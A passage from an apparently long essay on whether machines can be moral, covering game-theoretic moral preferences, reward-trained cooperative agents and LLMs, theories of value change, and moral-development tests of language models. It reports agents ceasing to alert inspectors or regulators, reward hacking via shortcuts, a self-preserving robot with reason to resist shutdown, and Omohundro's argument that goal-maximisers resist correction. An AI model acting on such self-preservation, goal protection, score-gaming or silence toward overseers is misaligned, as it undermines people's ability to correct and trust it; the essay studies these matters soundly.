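- If she expects the other player to cooperate, cooperating gives her (1 − κ) × 3 + κ × 3 = 3, and defecting gives her (1 − κ) × 5 + κ × 1 = 5 − 4κ. She is willing to cooperate if κ is at least 1/2.
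- If she expects the other player to defect, cooperating gives her (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 3 = 3κ, and defecting gives her 1. She is willing to cooperate if κ is at least 1/3.

The table compares her with a selfish player and with one who dislikes inequality. The brackets give the utility of the chosen act, then that of the alternative.

| Player | Expects cooperation | Expects defection |
|---|---|---|
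| Selfish | Defects (5, 3) | Defects (1, 0) |
| Inequity-averse, α = β = 0.5 | Cooperates (3, 2.5) | Defects (1, −2.5) |
| *Homo moralis*, κ = 0.4 | Defects (3.4, 3) | Cooperates (1.2, 1) |
| *Homo moralis*, κ = 0.6 | Cooperates (3, 2.6) | Cooperates (1.8, 1) |

With a κ of 0.4, Nora defects against people she expects to cooperate and cooperates with people she expects to defect. Defecting gains her 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so she is less tempted to defect when she expects defection. Few people would call this pattern moral. The inequity-averse player, who matches the other player's expected move, behaves more as we expect a decent person to.

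The formula also misses Clara's reason for returning the wallet. Nora considers how well she would do if everyone acted as she does, whereas Kant's test is whether everyone could act on a maxim. Suppose two people are equally likely to lose a wallet holding $100 in cash or to find it. If everybody keeps what they find, each person gains $100 half the time and loses $100 half the time, so on average nobody does worse than if everybody returned it. Nora is therefore indifferent if κ is 1, and keeps the wallet if κ is lower. If the wallet also holds cards worth $50 to the owner and nothing to anyone else, each person loses $25 on average when everybody keeps what they find, and Nora returns the wallet if κ is at least 2/3. Clara returns it in both cases because it belongs to somebody else.

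Alger and Weibull also worked out which degree of morality natural selection would favour when nobody can see anyone else's preferences. Suppose members of a rare new type do x in a population that does y, and each meets another of its own type with probability σ. Their average payoff is (1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x), which is Nora's utility function with σ in place of κ. If the existing population already chooses by that formula, no newcomers can do better by behaving differently. The stable degree of morality therefore equals σ, known as the index of assortativity. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that σ is zero under random matching, so selection then favours the selfish player.

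This result takes the matching process as given, whereas *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets agents choose whom they interact with. When they cannot see one another's preferences, every stable outcome pairs agents who carry the same label, and the types that prevail are efficient but "parochial". Both results explain how a motive like Nora's could have evolved, but they don't justify it. The fact that someone's ancestors seldom dealt with outsiders is no reason for her to treat a stranger worse.

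### Guilt and envy as rewards

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gave Fehr and Schmidt's two terms to programs that learned simple video games by trial and error. In the game Cleanup, five agents earn a point for every apple they pick, but apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. The agents can also fine one another. Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game.

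The researchers then lowered an agent's reward when it was ahead of the others or behind them. Since agents pick apples at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older apples counted for less. The penalty for being ahead worked best in Cleanup, provided enough agents had it. The penalty for being behind worked best in Harvest, where a single agent with it was enough to help the group because that agent fined those who picked too much.

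A selfish agent in Harvest gains immediately from overpicking but loses much later, and learning programs struggle to connect an act with a distant loss. A penalty for being ahead arrives immediately, so it gives the agent early warning of that loss. Hughes and colleagues fairly call their terms "reductionist models" of envy and guilt. The penalty for being ahead is the same whether an agent got there by greed or by luck, whereas the logic of guilt described earlier requires a belief that one is responsible. The Harvest result also shows that a group can behave well because one member is envious, so good outcomes are poor evidence of moral motives.

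### Rewards for keeping a norm

Researchers have since applied this approach to language models, which can also talk about morality. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward enforced a norm by penalising the model for defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated. Another was the two players' joint welfare, the sum of their payoffs. They had previously tried similar rewards on simpler learning agents.

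These rewards encourage different behaviour. With the payoffs from Nora's game, joint welfare is 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one of them does and 2 if neither does, so a model rewarded for joint welfare earns more by cooperating whatever the opponent does. The norm allows retaliation, because defecting against someone who has just defected carries no penalty. Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to play selfishly and then used moral rewards to make it unlearn the selfish strategy. Some of the strategies their models learned carried over to four other games.

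Designers state such rewards explicitly, whereas models trained on people's ratings learn values that nobody has written down. Training can also start from a utility function without using rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best moves for a selfish player and for a *Homo moralis* in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate those moves. The model may learn the correct moves without learning anything like the weighing that produced them.

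*MoralReason* (2025) rewards a model's moral reasoning as well as its decisions, then tests the model on dilemmas unlike those in training. Training towards utilitarianism raised the model's alignment score on the new dilemmas by 0.757, to 0.964. Training towards deontology raised it by 0.450, to 0.657, and virtue ethics was harder to train. McDowell would have expected trouble with virtue ethics, though a single experiment cannot show that his reason is the right one. The same method instilled utilitarianism in one model and deontology in another, so it does not help in choosing which theory to instil.

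Later experiments tested for transfer beyond games and dilemmas. In *Pedagogical Games*, from 2026, models trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings, although the training contained no moral language. The effect appeared only after repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games did not produce it, possibly because a player can do well in them by learning to return favours, which is little use where nobody can return one.

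*You Only Align Once* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-14B on one cooperation game and then placed 100 copies in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade. It gave these copies, and 100 copies of the model without this training, a prompt telling them to exploit others. The two populations behaved very differently, so the prompt did not simply override the effect of the training. In another experiment, adding one trained agent to a group of LLaMA agents raised cooperation from 62% to 90%. Among Mistral agents, cooperation rose from 36% to 79% in the basic version of the task, but only from 42% to 52% in another version. The other agents had no further training. They cooperated more because they had a more cooperative partner, which changed their circumstances but not their motives.

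Cooperating more often does not always do more good, either. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) optimised models for the welfare of their group. In two games where an untrained Qwen model never succeeded, the optimised versions usually succeeded. But in a game where the group needs only a certain total, players can contribute more than necessary and waste the surplus. Across the games, contributions could rise without a matching rise in welfare. Rewarding an agent for giving may therefore teach it to give regardless of need.

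### A reward for the whole group

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. Every agent's training depended on the group's total reward, with no estimate of each agent's contribution and no reward for moral behaviour as such. The share of team runs in which specialists planned or offered help to a teammate rose from about 10% early in training to almost 60% near the end.

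That could reflect growing concern for others, or that helping teammates earned the group its reward. Zarov and colleagues therefore tested the model at several stages of training on games it had not trained on. In a public goods game, agents' contributions peaked at 81% of what they had, at training step 100. They fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to only 50–53% by the end. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

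In another game, eight agents could each take a guaranteed 4 tokens by hunting hare or try for more by hunting stag, which required at least six of them. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. Their written reasoning focused more on the safety of the guaranteed payoff but did not become more self-interested. They also became less hostile, and the share of their tokens they spent against a rival team fell from 56% at step 50 to 10–12% near the end.

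Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. The agents cooperated when somebody enforced it or when it raised their own payoff in the game, and less when it depended on trust. This resembles Anna, who is honest where there is a camera, though the agents may have been cautious about other players rather than greedy. The researchers did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from rewarding the group.

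In some respects, the agents' concern also did not extend beyond their group. In one scenario, they could take control away from a human committee, but none did. At step 50 they raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run, but from step 100 they did so in at most 7% of runs. In another scenario, at least 99% of the agents refused to sign a falsified safety report at every stage, while the share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40% and then partly recovered. The decline may have occurred because training had not rewarded reporting to outsiders, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

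### Something at stake

In all these systems, someone other than the machine decides what counts as a reward. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) argues that an intelligent machine needs a goal of its own. Living things keep their temperature, energy and other bodily states within survivable limits, a process called homeostasis. Antonio Damasio, who had earlier studied the patient EVR, holds that feelings are how a mind registers whether this process is succeeding or failing. "Today's robots lack feelings," he and Kingson Man write, as quoted in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. They propose building robots from soft materials with many sensors, so that a robot can detect threats to its own body and must act to preserve itself.

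Such a machine might have an equivalent of feeling and, in their view, might care about what it does. This is one answer to Véliz's argument that nothing can value anything without feeling, although a machine with such an equivalent may still feel nothing. The proposal gives the machine self-interest before morality. A robot that fears damage has Anna's motive but not yet Clara's, and it also has a reason to resist people who want to switch it off.

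In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tried to derive concern for others from self-preservation. In three simple simulated environments, agents learned to keep their own internal state healthy. Some could observe a partner's internal state, which Yoshida and Man call "cognitive empathy". For others, the partner's state also affected their own ("affective empathy"). Only the agents with affective empathy learned to help.

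To see why, suppose each robot should have 10 units of energy, and its discomfort is the square of its shortfall. Robot P has 10 units and robot Q has 4, so their discomforts are 0 and 36. If P gives Q 2 units, their discomforts become 4 and 16. P learns not to give if it merely observes Q, because the gift raises its own discomfort from 0 to 4. But if Q's discomfort counts as P's own, the gift reduces P's total from 36 to 20, and P learns to give.

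In a later version, from *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), agents learn to infer a partner's hidden state from its outward signs of emotion. An agent does this based on how its own states produce such signs, so the method assumes that the two agents are built alike.

The main finding recalls Hume, in that no agent acted on its knowledge of another's need until that need affected what the agent was already trying to achieve. But reinforcement learning guarantees much of this result, because a program that learns only from its reward will not learn to help when helping never changes the reward. The simulations therefore cannot settle whether a belief can motivate a person. Affective empathy of this kind also has a weakness, because an agent that responds to visible signs of distress could relieve its own discomfort by looking away.

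### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen had questioned the use of a single utility function for all motives in *Rational Fools* (1977). Peter and Schmid's *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) summarises his critique as depending on a distinction between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. In Sen's example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), your concern about other people being tortured is sympathy if hearing about it makes you sick. It is commitment if hearing about it does not make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Acting on sympathy can make you feel better, but commitment drives what Sen called a wedge between what people choose and their own welfare.

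Yoshida and Man's helpful robots have sympathy in this sense, because each relieves its own discomfort by relieving its partner's. Clara's motive is commitment. She might feel nothing about the owner and still think she owes him the wallet.

A defender of utility functions can treat commitment as one more preference. If Clara would give up at most $500 to return the wallet, we can record that returning it is worth 500 to her, and the function will predict what she does. Sen complained that economists then expect one ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her view of what she should do and her actual choices. He wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed metarankings, which are rankings of preference rankings. Anna, for example, ranks keeping the wallet above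 returning it, but she might also think it would be better to have the opposite preference, a thought that no number attached to the wallet records.

The objection doesn't undermine the predictions, and it applies less to *Homo moralis* than to the robots. If Nora has a κ of 0.6 and cooperates with a defector, she knows she will get 0 points, and part of her motive is a payoff that nobody will receive. As long as we don't read her utility as a measure of her welfare, the formula allows for Sen's wedge. But it still lets a large enough payoff outweigh moral concern. If the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises from 5 points to 50, defecting is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 1 = 20.6 to her, so she defects.

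*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* adds a different criticism. If payoffs are amounts of money, *Homo moralis* has to treat two choices alike whenever they lead to the same amounts, but some experiments show that people treat such choices differently. How a choice is described can also matter, so Clara might well react differently to "keep the money" and "steal the money".

Engineers have ranked moral norms to try to keep them from being outweighed. Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built *MoralityGym*, a set of 98 simulated dilemmas in which an agent has a task, such as reaching a green square, and receives a separate morality score. In one, a trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever so that the trolley kills three others instead, or push one person onto the track, killing that person but saving the five. If the norm against personally harming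 someone ranks above the norm of minimising deaths, the two get weights of 200 and 1. Doing nothing then scores 200/201, pulling the lever 200.4/201 and pushing 0.8/201. If the ranking is reversed, pushing scores highest.

The weights come close to a strict priority, but they still allow trades. A 0.1% risk of pushing someone subtracts 0.2 points, and reducing the deaths from five to three adds 0.4, so an agent should accept the risk if that is the only way to save two lives. That may be sensible, but it conflicts with the idea that some things should never be traded. Rosen and colleagues also found that standard methods for training agents under safety constraints had serious limitations on these dilemmas.

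### What a rewarded agent wants

A second worry, about learning machines in particular, is that an agent rewarded for good acts may come to value the reward and treat the acts as a means to it. Anna returns the wallet so that the police will leave her alone, and a machine might return it to get a high score. Kant would call Anna's motive self-love, and he would say the same of the machine's if it had a self.

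The usual reply is that a reward need not be the trained system's goal. Training uses the reward only to make acts that scored well more likely. The system need not represent the reward at all, and it can keep behaving as it learned to after training and rewards have stopped. Alger and Weibull's theory has the same structure. Selection acts only on material payoffs, but when similar agents tend to meet each other, it produces agents who also care about something else. Similarly, even if Clara's parents praised her for honesty when she was small, it does not follow that she returned the wallet for praise.

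One of Tennant and colleagues' results supports this reply. When they tested the model rewarded for joint welfare on new games, it kept cooperating even where defecting would have raised joint welfare. A model pursuing its old reward would have switched to defecting, and so would a model that cared about the two players' welfare. This one seems to have acquired a habit like Ben's, or it may have been too small to understand the new payoffs. The reply shows that a reward can produce a disposition that is not aimed at the reward, but it doesn't establish which disposition the reward produces.

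A trained model may still be aiming at the score. Zarov and colleagues had to protect their training tasks against shortcuts such as lookup tables and leaked reference answers, which can earn the reward without the intended work. A model that takes such a shortcut may only be repeating what earned reward before, but a more capable one could work out how its trainers score it and act accordingly. Machines like Anna, Ben and Clara would all earn full marks for returning wallets in training, because a reward can depend only on what the scoring program detects, and an agent in training is always being observed. Training on the score alone therefore does not favour a machine like Clara over the other two, though developers can also train models on explanations and principles.

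## Can becoming better be calculated? 2014–2026

Anna returned the wallet because of the camera. Suppose she now wonders whether to become someone like Clara, who would return it for the owner's sake. Kant held that she has a duty to try. If she judges the attempt by her present values, it looks like a mistake, because she would end up giving back money she now wants to keep. She could instead judge it by the values she would end up with, but she does not hold those values. A machine that learns from rewards avoids this problem only because its makers choose what to reward. An agent that developed itself would have to choose by the values it meant to change.

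### Choosing what one cannot yet value

The American philosopher L. A. Paul gave the problem its best-known form. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, and that the change is permanent. All your friends have done it and love it, but they say no human can understand what it is like. You can't simply trust their enthusiasm, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

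Paul thinks that some real choices have the same structure, such as whether to have a first child or, for someone born deaf, whether to get a cochlear implant. Having the child or getting the implant teaches a person what something is like, as tasting durian for the first time does, and also changes what she wants.

In standard decision theory, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that nobody can do this for a transformative experience. How good the outcome is for you depends largely on what it will be like, and you can learn that only by having the experience, so you have no value to put into the calculation. According to a review of *Transformative Experience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls the problem "doubly serious" because the experience may also change the preferences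 by which you would judge it. She advises asking whether you want to discover who you will become.

Paul leaves morality aside, but moral change may be among the most transformative kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* cites studies in which people treated moral character and personality as most central to who someone is. The first half of Paul's argument is weaker in Anna's case, though. Elizabeth Harman replied to Paul that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Similarly, Anna presumably cares about her friends, so she has some idea of what it would be like to care about a stranger. Her main difficulty is that her preferences would change.

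In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard questions whether people change their values by making a single decision. Earlier writers had assumed that a person decides to be changed and the change then runs its course, according to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine. Callard thinks people acquire a value by working at it, a process she calls aspiration. Someone who takes a music class to learn to love music cannot yet have a music lover's reasons for listening. The student's reason is "proleptic", meaning she acts on what she admits is a defective version of a reason she expects to grasp later. The Portobello Bookshop's summary of the book adds that aspirants are torn between their old view of what is valuable and the one they are trying to acquire.

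Anna might practise by returning small things when nobody is watching and asking the owners what they would have lost. This is a more realistic picture of moral change than suddenly becoming a vampire. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* grants that Callard's *Aspiration* describes a real phenomenon, but objects that her aspirants have only intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire to do it. A Humean would then ask what motivates them. Anna could be motivated by wanting to be like Clara, although she does not yet care about what Clara cares about. Her reason for returning things is "whatever Clara sees in this", and the phrase becomes more specific as she learns. A program could also have such a placeholder, in the form of a quantity whose value it has yet to learn.

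### One sum for several selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018, published as a book in 2019) proposes that a person should choose as if she were the chief executive of a corporation made up of her past, present and future selves. She uses her present beliefs about the facts, but values each option by a weighted average of the values her different selves would give it.

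Suppose Anna is considering a course of moral training. She rates taking it at 4, but the Anna it would produce would rate having taken it at 9. She rates not taking it at 6, and so would her later, untrained self. If the future self has a weight of w and the present self 1 − w, then:

- training is worth (1 − w) × 4 + w × 9 = 4 + 5w;
- no training is worth (1 − w) × 6 + w × 6 = 6.

Anna should train if 4 + 5w is greater than 6, which means that w must exceed 0.4.

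Anna may not know how she would feel after the course. Pettigrew answers Paul by treating this like any other uncertainty. If half of those who take the course later rate it at 9 and half at 5, Anna can expect a future rating of 7, and she should train only if w exceeds 2/3. Paul objects that someone who chooses by statistics about other people does not make the decision authentically her own. Pettigrew replies that the statistics are evidence about the chooser's own future values, not a way of letting the majority decide what the chooser ought to value. He seems right, since Anna would be using other people's reports to predict her own reaction.

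The weight is harder to justify. Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on it. He suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present one by shared memories, beliefs and values, or by sacrifices one self made for another. He borrows this idea from Derek Parfit, who imagined a young Russian socialist about to inherit large estates. The young man fears he will lose his ideals with age, so he signs the land over to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let his older self revoke the gift. Many readers think she should keep the promise, as if the older man had no right to speak for the younger.

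Averaging also requires all the selves to use the same scale. If we had no way to compare trained Anna's ratings with present Anna's, we could double trained Anna's 9 to 18, and the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 1/7. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replied in 2022 that comparisons between selves may not be possible, and that it is wrong to treat one's future self like a third party.

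Callard's point about gradual change also affects the calculation. Suppose Anna can stop halfway through the course, and that the successive Annas would give these ratings:

| Option | Untrained Anna | Half-trained Anna | Fully trained Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6 | | |
| Half the course | 5.5 | 7.5 | |
| The whole course | 4 | 7 | 9 |

If Anna gives her present self a weight of 0.7 and her next self 0.3, she would refuse to commit to the whole course, which scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5, against 6 for declining. But she would agree to the first half, which scores 6.1. Once half-trained, she would agree to the rest, which scores 7.6 against 7.5 for stopping. Two reasonable decisions would therefore lead her to complete the course she had refused as a whole.

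Pettigrew thinks people may also give weight to their past selves. If half-trained Anna gives a weight of 0.2 to her untrained self, 0.5 to her present self and 0.3 to her future self, finishing the course scores 7.0 and stopping scores 7.1, so she stops. Whether Anna becomes like Clara can depend on how the course is divided and how much weight she gives her past self.

### Better by which lights?

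Now suppose someone offers Anna a job instead of a course, and the job would gradually make her callous. She rates taking it at 4 and refusing it at 6. Once callous, she would rate her new life at 9. These are the same numbers as before, so with any weight above 0.4 Anna should take the job. So no rule that uses only these ratings and weights can distinguish moral training from moral decay.

Pettigrew saw this problem and describes a case in which a person can either resist an oppressive society or come to approve of it. Suppose resistance would achieve a little, and her past, present and future selves would all rate it at 6. Her past and present selves rate giving in at 5, but her future self, having learned to value the oppression, rates it at 9. If all three selves are weighted equally, giving in wins with an average of 6.33 against 6 for resisting. Pettigrew calls some conclusions of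 this kind monstrous, and considers two remedies.

One option is to give no weight to any self whose values are impermissible. The callous job then scores 4 and Anna refuses it, but the formula does not specify which values are impermissible, so someone has to. The other option is to give less weight to selves whose values are far from the present self's. This protects Anna from sudden corruption but also holds back sudden improvement, because trained Anna and callous Anna lose the same weight if they are equally far from present Anna.

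Anna might also consult her preferences about her own preferences, as in Sen's metarankings. Pettigrew denies that these higher-order preferences should always take priority, because a person whose two levels conflict could resolve the conflict by changing either. For example, a debt collector who is ashamed of his pity might wish to be more callous. Pettigrew asks of anyone who claims to have improved their values by reflection, "by which lights would we judge whether they had been improved?"

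Approving of a change afterwards doesn't show that it was an improvement either. Pettigrew discusses a worry about this, raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a paper on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. If a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it afterwards only because it changed those values. Callous Anna would approve of the job for the same reason.

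A standard of "better" has to come from outside the ratings, but it could still be formal. Suppose we score each self by how often it takes account of other people's claims in a fixed set of test cases. Present Anna scores 0.4, trained Anna 0.8 and callous Anna 0.1. We then forbid her to choose any option that lowers this score, and use Pettigrew's sum to decide among the rest. A computer could apply this rule, which allows the course and excludes the job. But choosing the test cases takes moral judgement, and an agent that follows the rule can never discover that the test was bad. The definition of moral progress in *Bounded Morality* has the same limit.

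Under a more open standard, we might count a change as an improvement if it results from learning facts and removing inconsistencies, whatever values it leads to. This excludes callousness caused by exhaustion or flattery, but it may not exclude the callousness of someone who has met many liars and reasons consistently from the experience. Anyone who accepts that callousness as an improvement has judged that learning facts and removing inconsistencies is a good guide to morality, which the procedure cannot establish by itself.

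### Why a fixed goal resists change

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most systems that maximise a utility function will try to protect it. Such a system uses its current function to judge every future, including futures in which that function has changed. His example is an agent that loves books. If someone altered its utility function so that it enjoyed burning them, it would destroy books. That outcome is terrible by the agent's current function, so it has reason to prevent the alteration, even though it would enjoy burning books afterwards.

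In Pettigrew's terms, the agent gives its future self a weight of zero. Anna would then score training at 4 and staying as she is at 6, so she would refuse to train. To reason this way, an agent only has to foresee what its successor would do; it doesn't need a survival instinct or a fear of change. Resistance to change is welcome in a generous machine, but a callous one would resist becoming generous for the same reason.

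Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as a utility function that assigns value to its own replacement. A more useful design for self-development is an agent that is unsure what its goal should be. Pettigrew describes a theory like this for people, in which our values are estimates of what is objectively valuable. In his example, a 20-year-old is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life is worth 9 or 1, and is sure that civilian life is worth 5, so both options are now worth 5 to her. By 30 she will be 90% confident one way or the other, and a soldier's life will then seem worth either 8.2 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) or 1.8 (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1).

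Suppose a machine has these estimates about two policies, and a reliable teacher offers it the same information before it chooses. If the news is good, it will pick the first policy, at 8.2, and if the news is bad, it will pick the second, at 5. On average it will get 6.6, which is 1.6 more than if it chose now. The machine therefore has a reason to let the teacher change what it values. Its real goal is a placeholder, like Anna's "whatever Clara sees in this", so it treats the change as learning about that goal.

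Pettigrew rejects the theory for people because it requires a single correct set of values. Engineers could avoid this objection by defining the correct values as, for example, those the machine's users would hold after careful reflection. But the machine would still resist any change it did not regard as learning. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who has just taken magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will believe he is floating in outer space, but has no reason to believe it now. A machine could regard an engineer's attempt to rewrite its rules of evidence in the same way, even if the old rules were wrong.

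Engineers could instead have the machine give weight to its successors' utilities, as Pettigrew recommends for people. Such a machine would accept some changes of goal, but it might also turn itself into something that assigns high utility to every outcome. A simpler machine that acts on learned habits, without predicting how a change would affect its goals, would have no reason to resist the change or to seek improvement.

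### Artificial virtuous agents

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke, who analysed how much computation ethics takes, has also tried to build machines that acquire virtues. In *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis that collects this work, Stenseke (2025) argues that engineers should develop moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices the machines will join. Two of its papers describe "artificial virtuous agents". The second places them in a simulated tragedy of the commons, where each agent does best by taking more for itself but all suffer if everyone does.

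The design treats a virtue such as generosity as a disposition to respond to certain situations in a particular way. The agents learn from experience, guided by a reward that Stenseke calls eudaimonic, after Aristotle's word for a flourishing life. The learning rule strengthens a disposition when the resulting acts bring the agent closer to flourishing, as the reward defines it, and otherwise weakens the disposition.

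In a simplified version, an agent's generosity is its probability of sharing food when another agent is hungry, starting at 0.5. Each time it shares, the rule adds 0.1 if the result scores well and subtracts 0.1 if it scores badly. After three good results and one bad one, the probability is 0.7. The agent has no rule for when to share, and its character depends on how its past sharing turned out.

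In the simulation, the agents learned to cooperate. This is evidence that a program can acquire stable dispositions without being given a list of duties, an approach that earlier writers on machine ethics had often recommended but seldom tried. It is weaker evidence of virtue in McDowell's sense, because a simulated commons contains few of the hard cases in which a kind person has to see what matters.

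The agents do not choose the standard by which they develop. A designer who defines flourishing as the good of the group has already decided what counts as better. If the reward instead counted only an agent's own food, and sharing left it with less, the same learning rule would make the agent stingy. The agents resemble Ben, who acts from habit, more than Anna, who is trying to change herself.

### Cultivation through roles

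Confucian philosophers have long treated self-cultivation as the centre of ethics, and they think people cultivate themselves largely through their roles and relationships. In the fourth century BC, Mencius held that everyone is born with four moral "sprouts", including compassion and a sense of respect, which grow into virtues if they are cared for.

Robots have no such sprouts, as Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, concedes, but she argues that they can still carry the principles. She draws seven rules from the virtues in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius:

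1. Fulfil your assigned role first and foremost.
2. Do not do to people what they would most dislike when there are other options.
3. Speak and act in a trustworthy way.
4. Judge each situation flexibly and do what is appropriate to it.
5. Be humble in manner and speech.
6. Respect the task and the person you are talking to.
7. Help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this breaks the first or second rule, and refuse to help with evil projects.

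Under the first rule, what a robot should do depends on its job. In the trolley dilemma, a robot that drives the trolley should divert it towards the one person, while a robot that happens to be passing should do nothing. A self-driving car should not sacrifice its driver to save a school bus. The second rule comes from Confucius's saying that we should not impose on others what we would not want ourselves. Since a robot wants nothing, Liu proposes giving it a scale of human preferences to consult.

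Liu puts roles first because she wants powerful machines to have limited responsibilities. This risks making a robot loyal to a bad role. Confucius thought that a loyal minister should also offer his ruler honest counsel, but the seven rules do not include this. They also do not require the robot to improve itself. The robot learns from examples how to be trustworthy in new situations, and it helps people improve morally, but its own virtues are part of its initial design. Liu hopes that designers can make robots morally better than people, so on her plan the designers do most of the cultivation.

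In *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (2024), the philosopher Bongrae Seok begins with Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a fixed use. A program that merely delivers virtuous behaviour on request would be such a vessel. Seok points out that current assistants treat their users generically and anonymously, and suggests training systems to recognise what they owe to a particular person as a friend, adviser or companion. Moral dispositions could then emerge from the relationship. The philosopher Sor-Hoon Tan doubts this because she thinks present AI lacks genuine relationships with people. Seok leaves open whether a machine could learn the feeling and inner dedication that Confucians expect of a cultivated person.

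Even without an answer, the emphasis on relationships helps with Paul's problem. A student can start to pursue a value before she grasps it if her teachers already grasp it and can tell her when she has misunderstood. This works only if the people she learns from are good guides. A companion robot that learned from a lonely user who enjoyed flattery could become an expert flatterer, and both might judge that it had improved. To learn anything better, it would need someone able and willing to correct it, as Confucius corrected his students.

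## Testing language models for moral development, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure moral development in language models by giving them tests that psychologists developed for people. They used the Defining Issues Test early on, which scores how highly someone ranks principled considerations when thinking about a dilemma.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT 5

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, tested seven models on nine dilemmas. Five came from the original test. The researchers left out the sixth, on whether a doctor should give a suffering patient an overdose, because most of the models would not answer it. They wrote the other four so that the models could not have seen them in training. In one, a teacher called Rajesh can rent a home near his school only if he hides from his vegetarian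 neighbours that he eats meat. Each dilemma came in 48 versions, with the considerations and the possible answers in different orders.

GPT-4 had a P score of 55.7, within the range of 53 to 63 that surveys report for graduate students. Tanmay and colleagues placed most of the other models with college students and average adults. GPT-3 scored 29.8, slightly below the 30.6 that a program would get by ranking the considerations at random. (If three of the 12 considerations are principled, a random ranking earns a quarter of the points on average, and if four are, it earns a third.)

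A random ranking scores about 30, the same as senior high school pupils and higher than junior high school pupils, who score about 20. A pupil may score low because she cares more about the law or her friends' opinions, whereas GPT-3 scored low because it often picked the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever they were. The same score can therefore reflect either a stage of moral development, which Rest designed the test to measure, or a failure to follow the instructions.

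The averages also hide large differences between dilemmas. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on a dilemma about a school newspaper but worse than most of the other models on Rajesh's dilemma. The models all gave the same answer about whether to hire a member of a minority in a prejudiced community, yet they all had poor P scores on that dilemma.

In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave four later models the second version of the test, which has five new dilemmas. Each model took it ten times in the last week of August 2025. The table gives the average scores. The first three columns show how much weight the models gave to personal interests, existing norms and principles. N2 is the index that also rises when a model rates personal interests low.

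| Model | Personal interests | Norms | Principles (P) | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

All four models scored at or slightly above the level of graduate students. ChatGPT's P score rose from one version to the next, while Claude's fell. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent adjustments during training held Claude 4.1 back, but they could not check this. Claude's drop is weak evidence about development either way, because the researchers compared finished products and did not follow any system while it was learning. Kohlberg interviewed the same Chicago boys repeatedly, so a drop this large in one of them would have counted as evidence against his theory.

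A model's moral stage also depends on how it is tested. A 2025 *EMNLP* paper, which tested models in the role of a teacher, reports that one Qwen model's stage score rose from 2.68 to 2.81 with its reasoning mode on. Many models, especially Chinese ones, scored substantially higher in Chinese than in English. Kim, Hong and Kim (2026), in *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, wrote prompts that put a model at a chosen Kohlberg stage and used the Defining Issues Test to confirm that the prompts worked. People can play roles too, but they can step out of a role and tell us what they think, whereas a language model with no assigned role still answers as the assistant its developers trained it to be.

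### Thirteen models at the top of the scale

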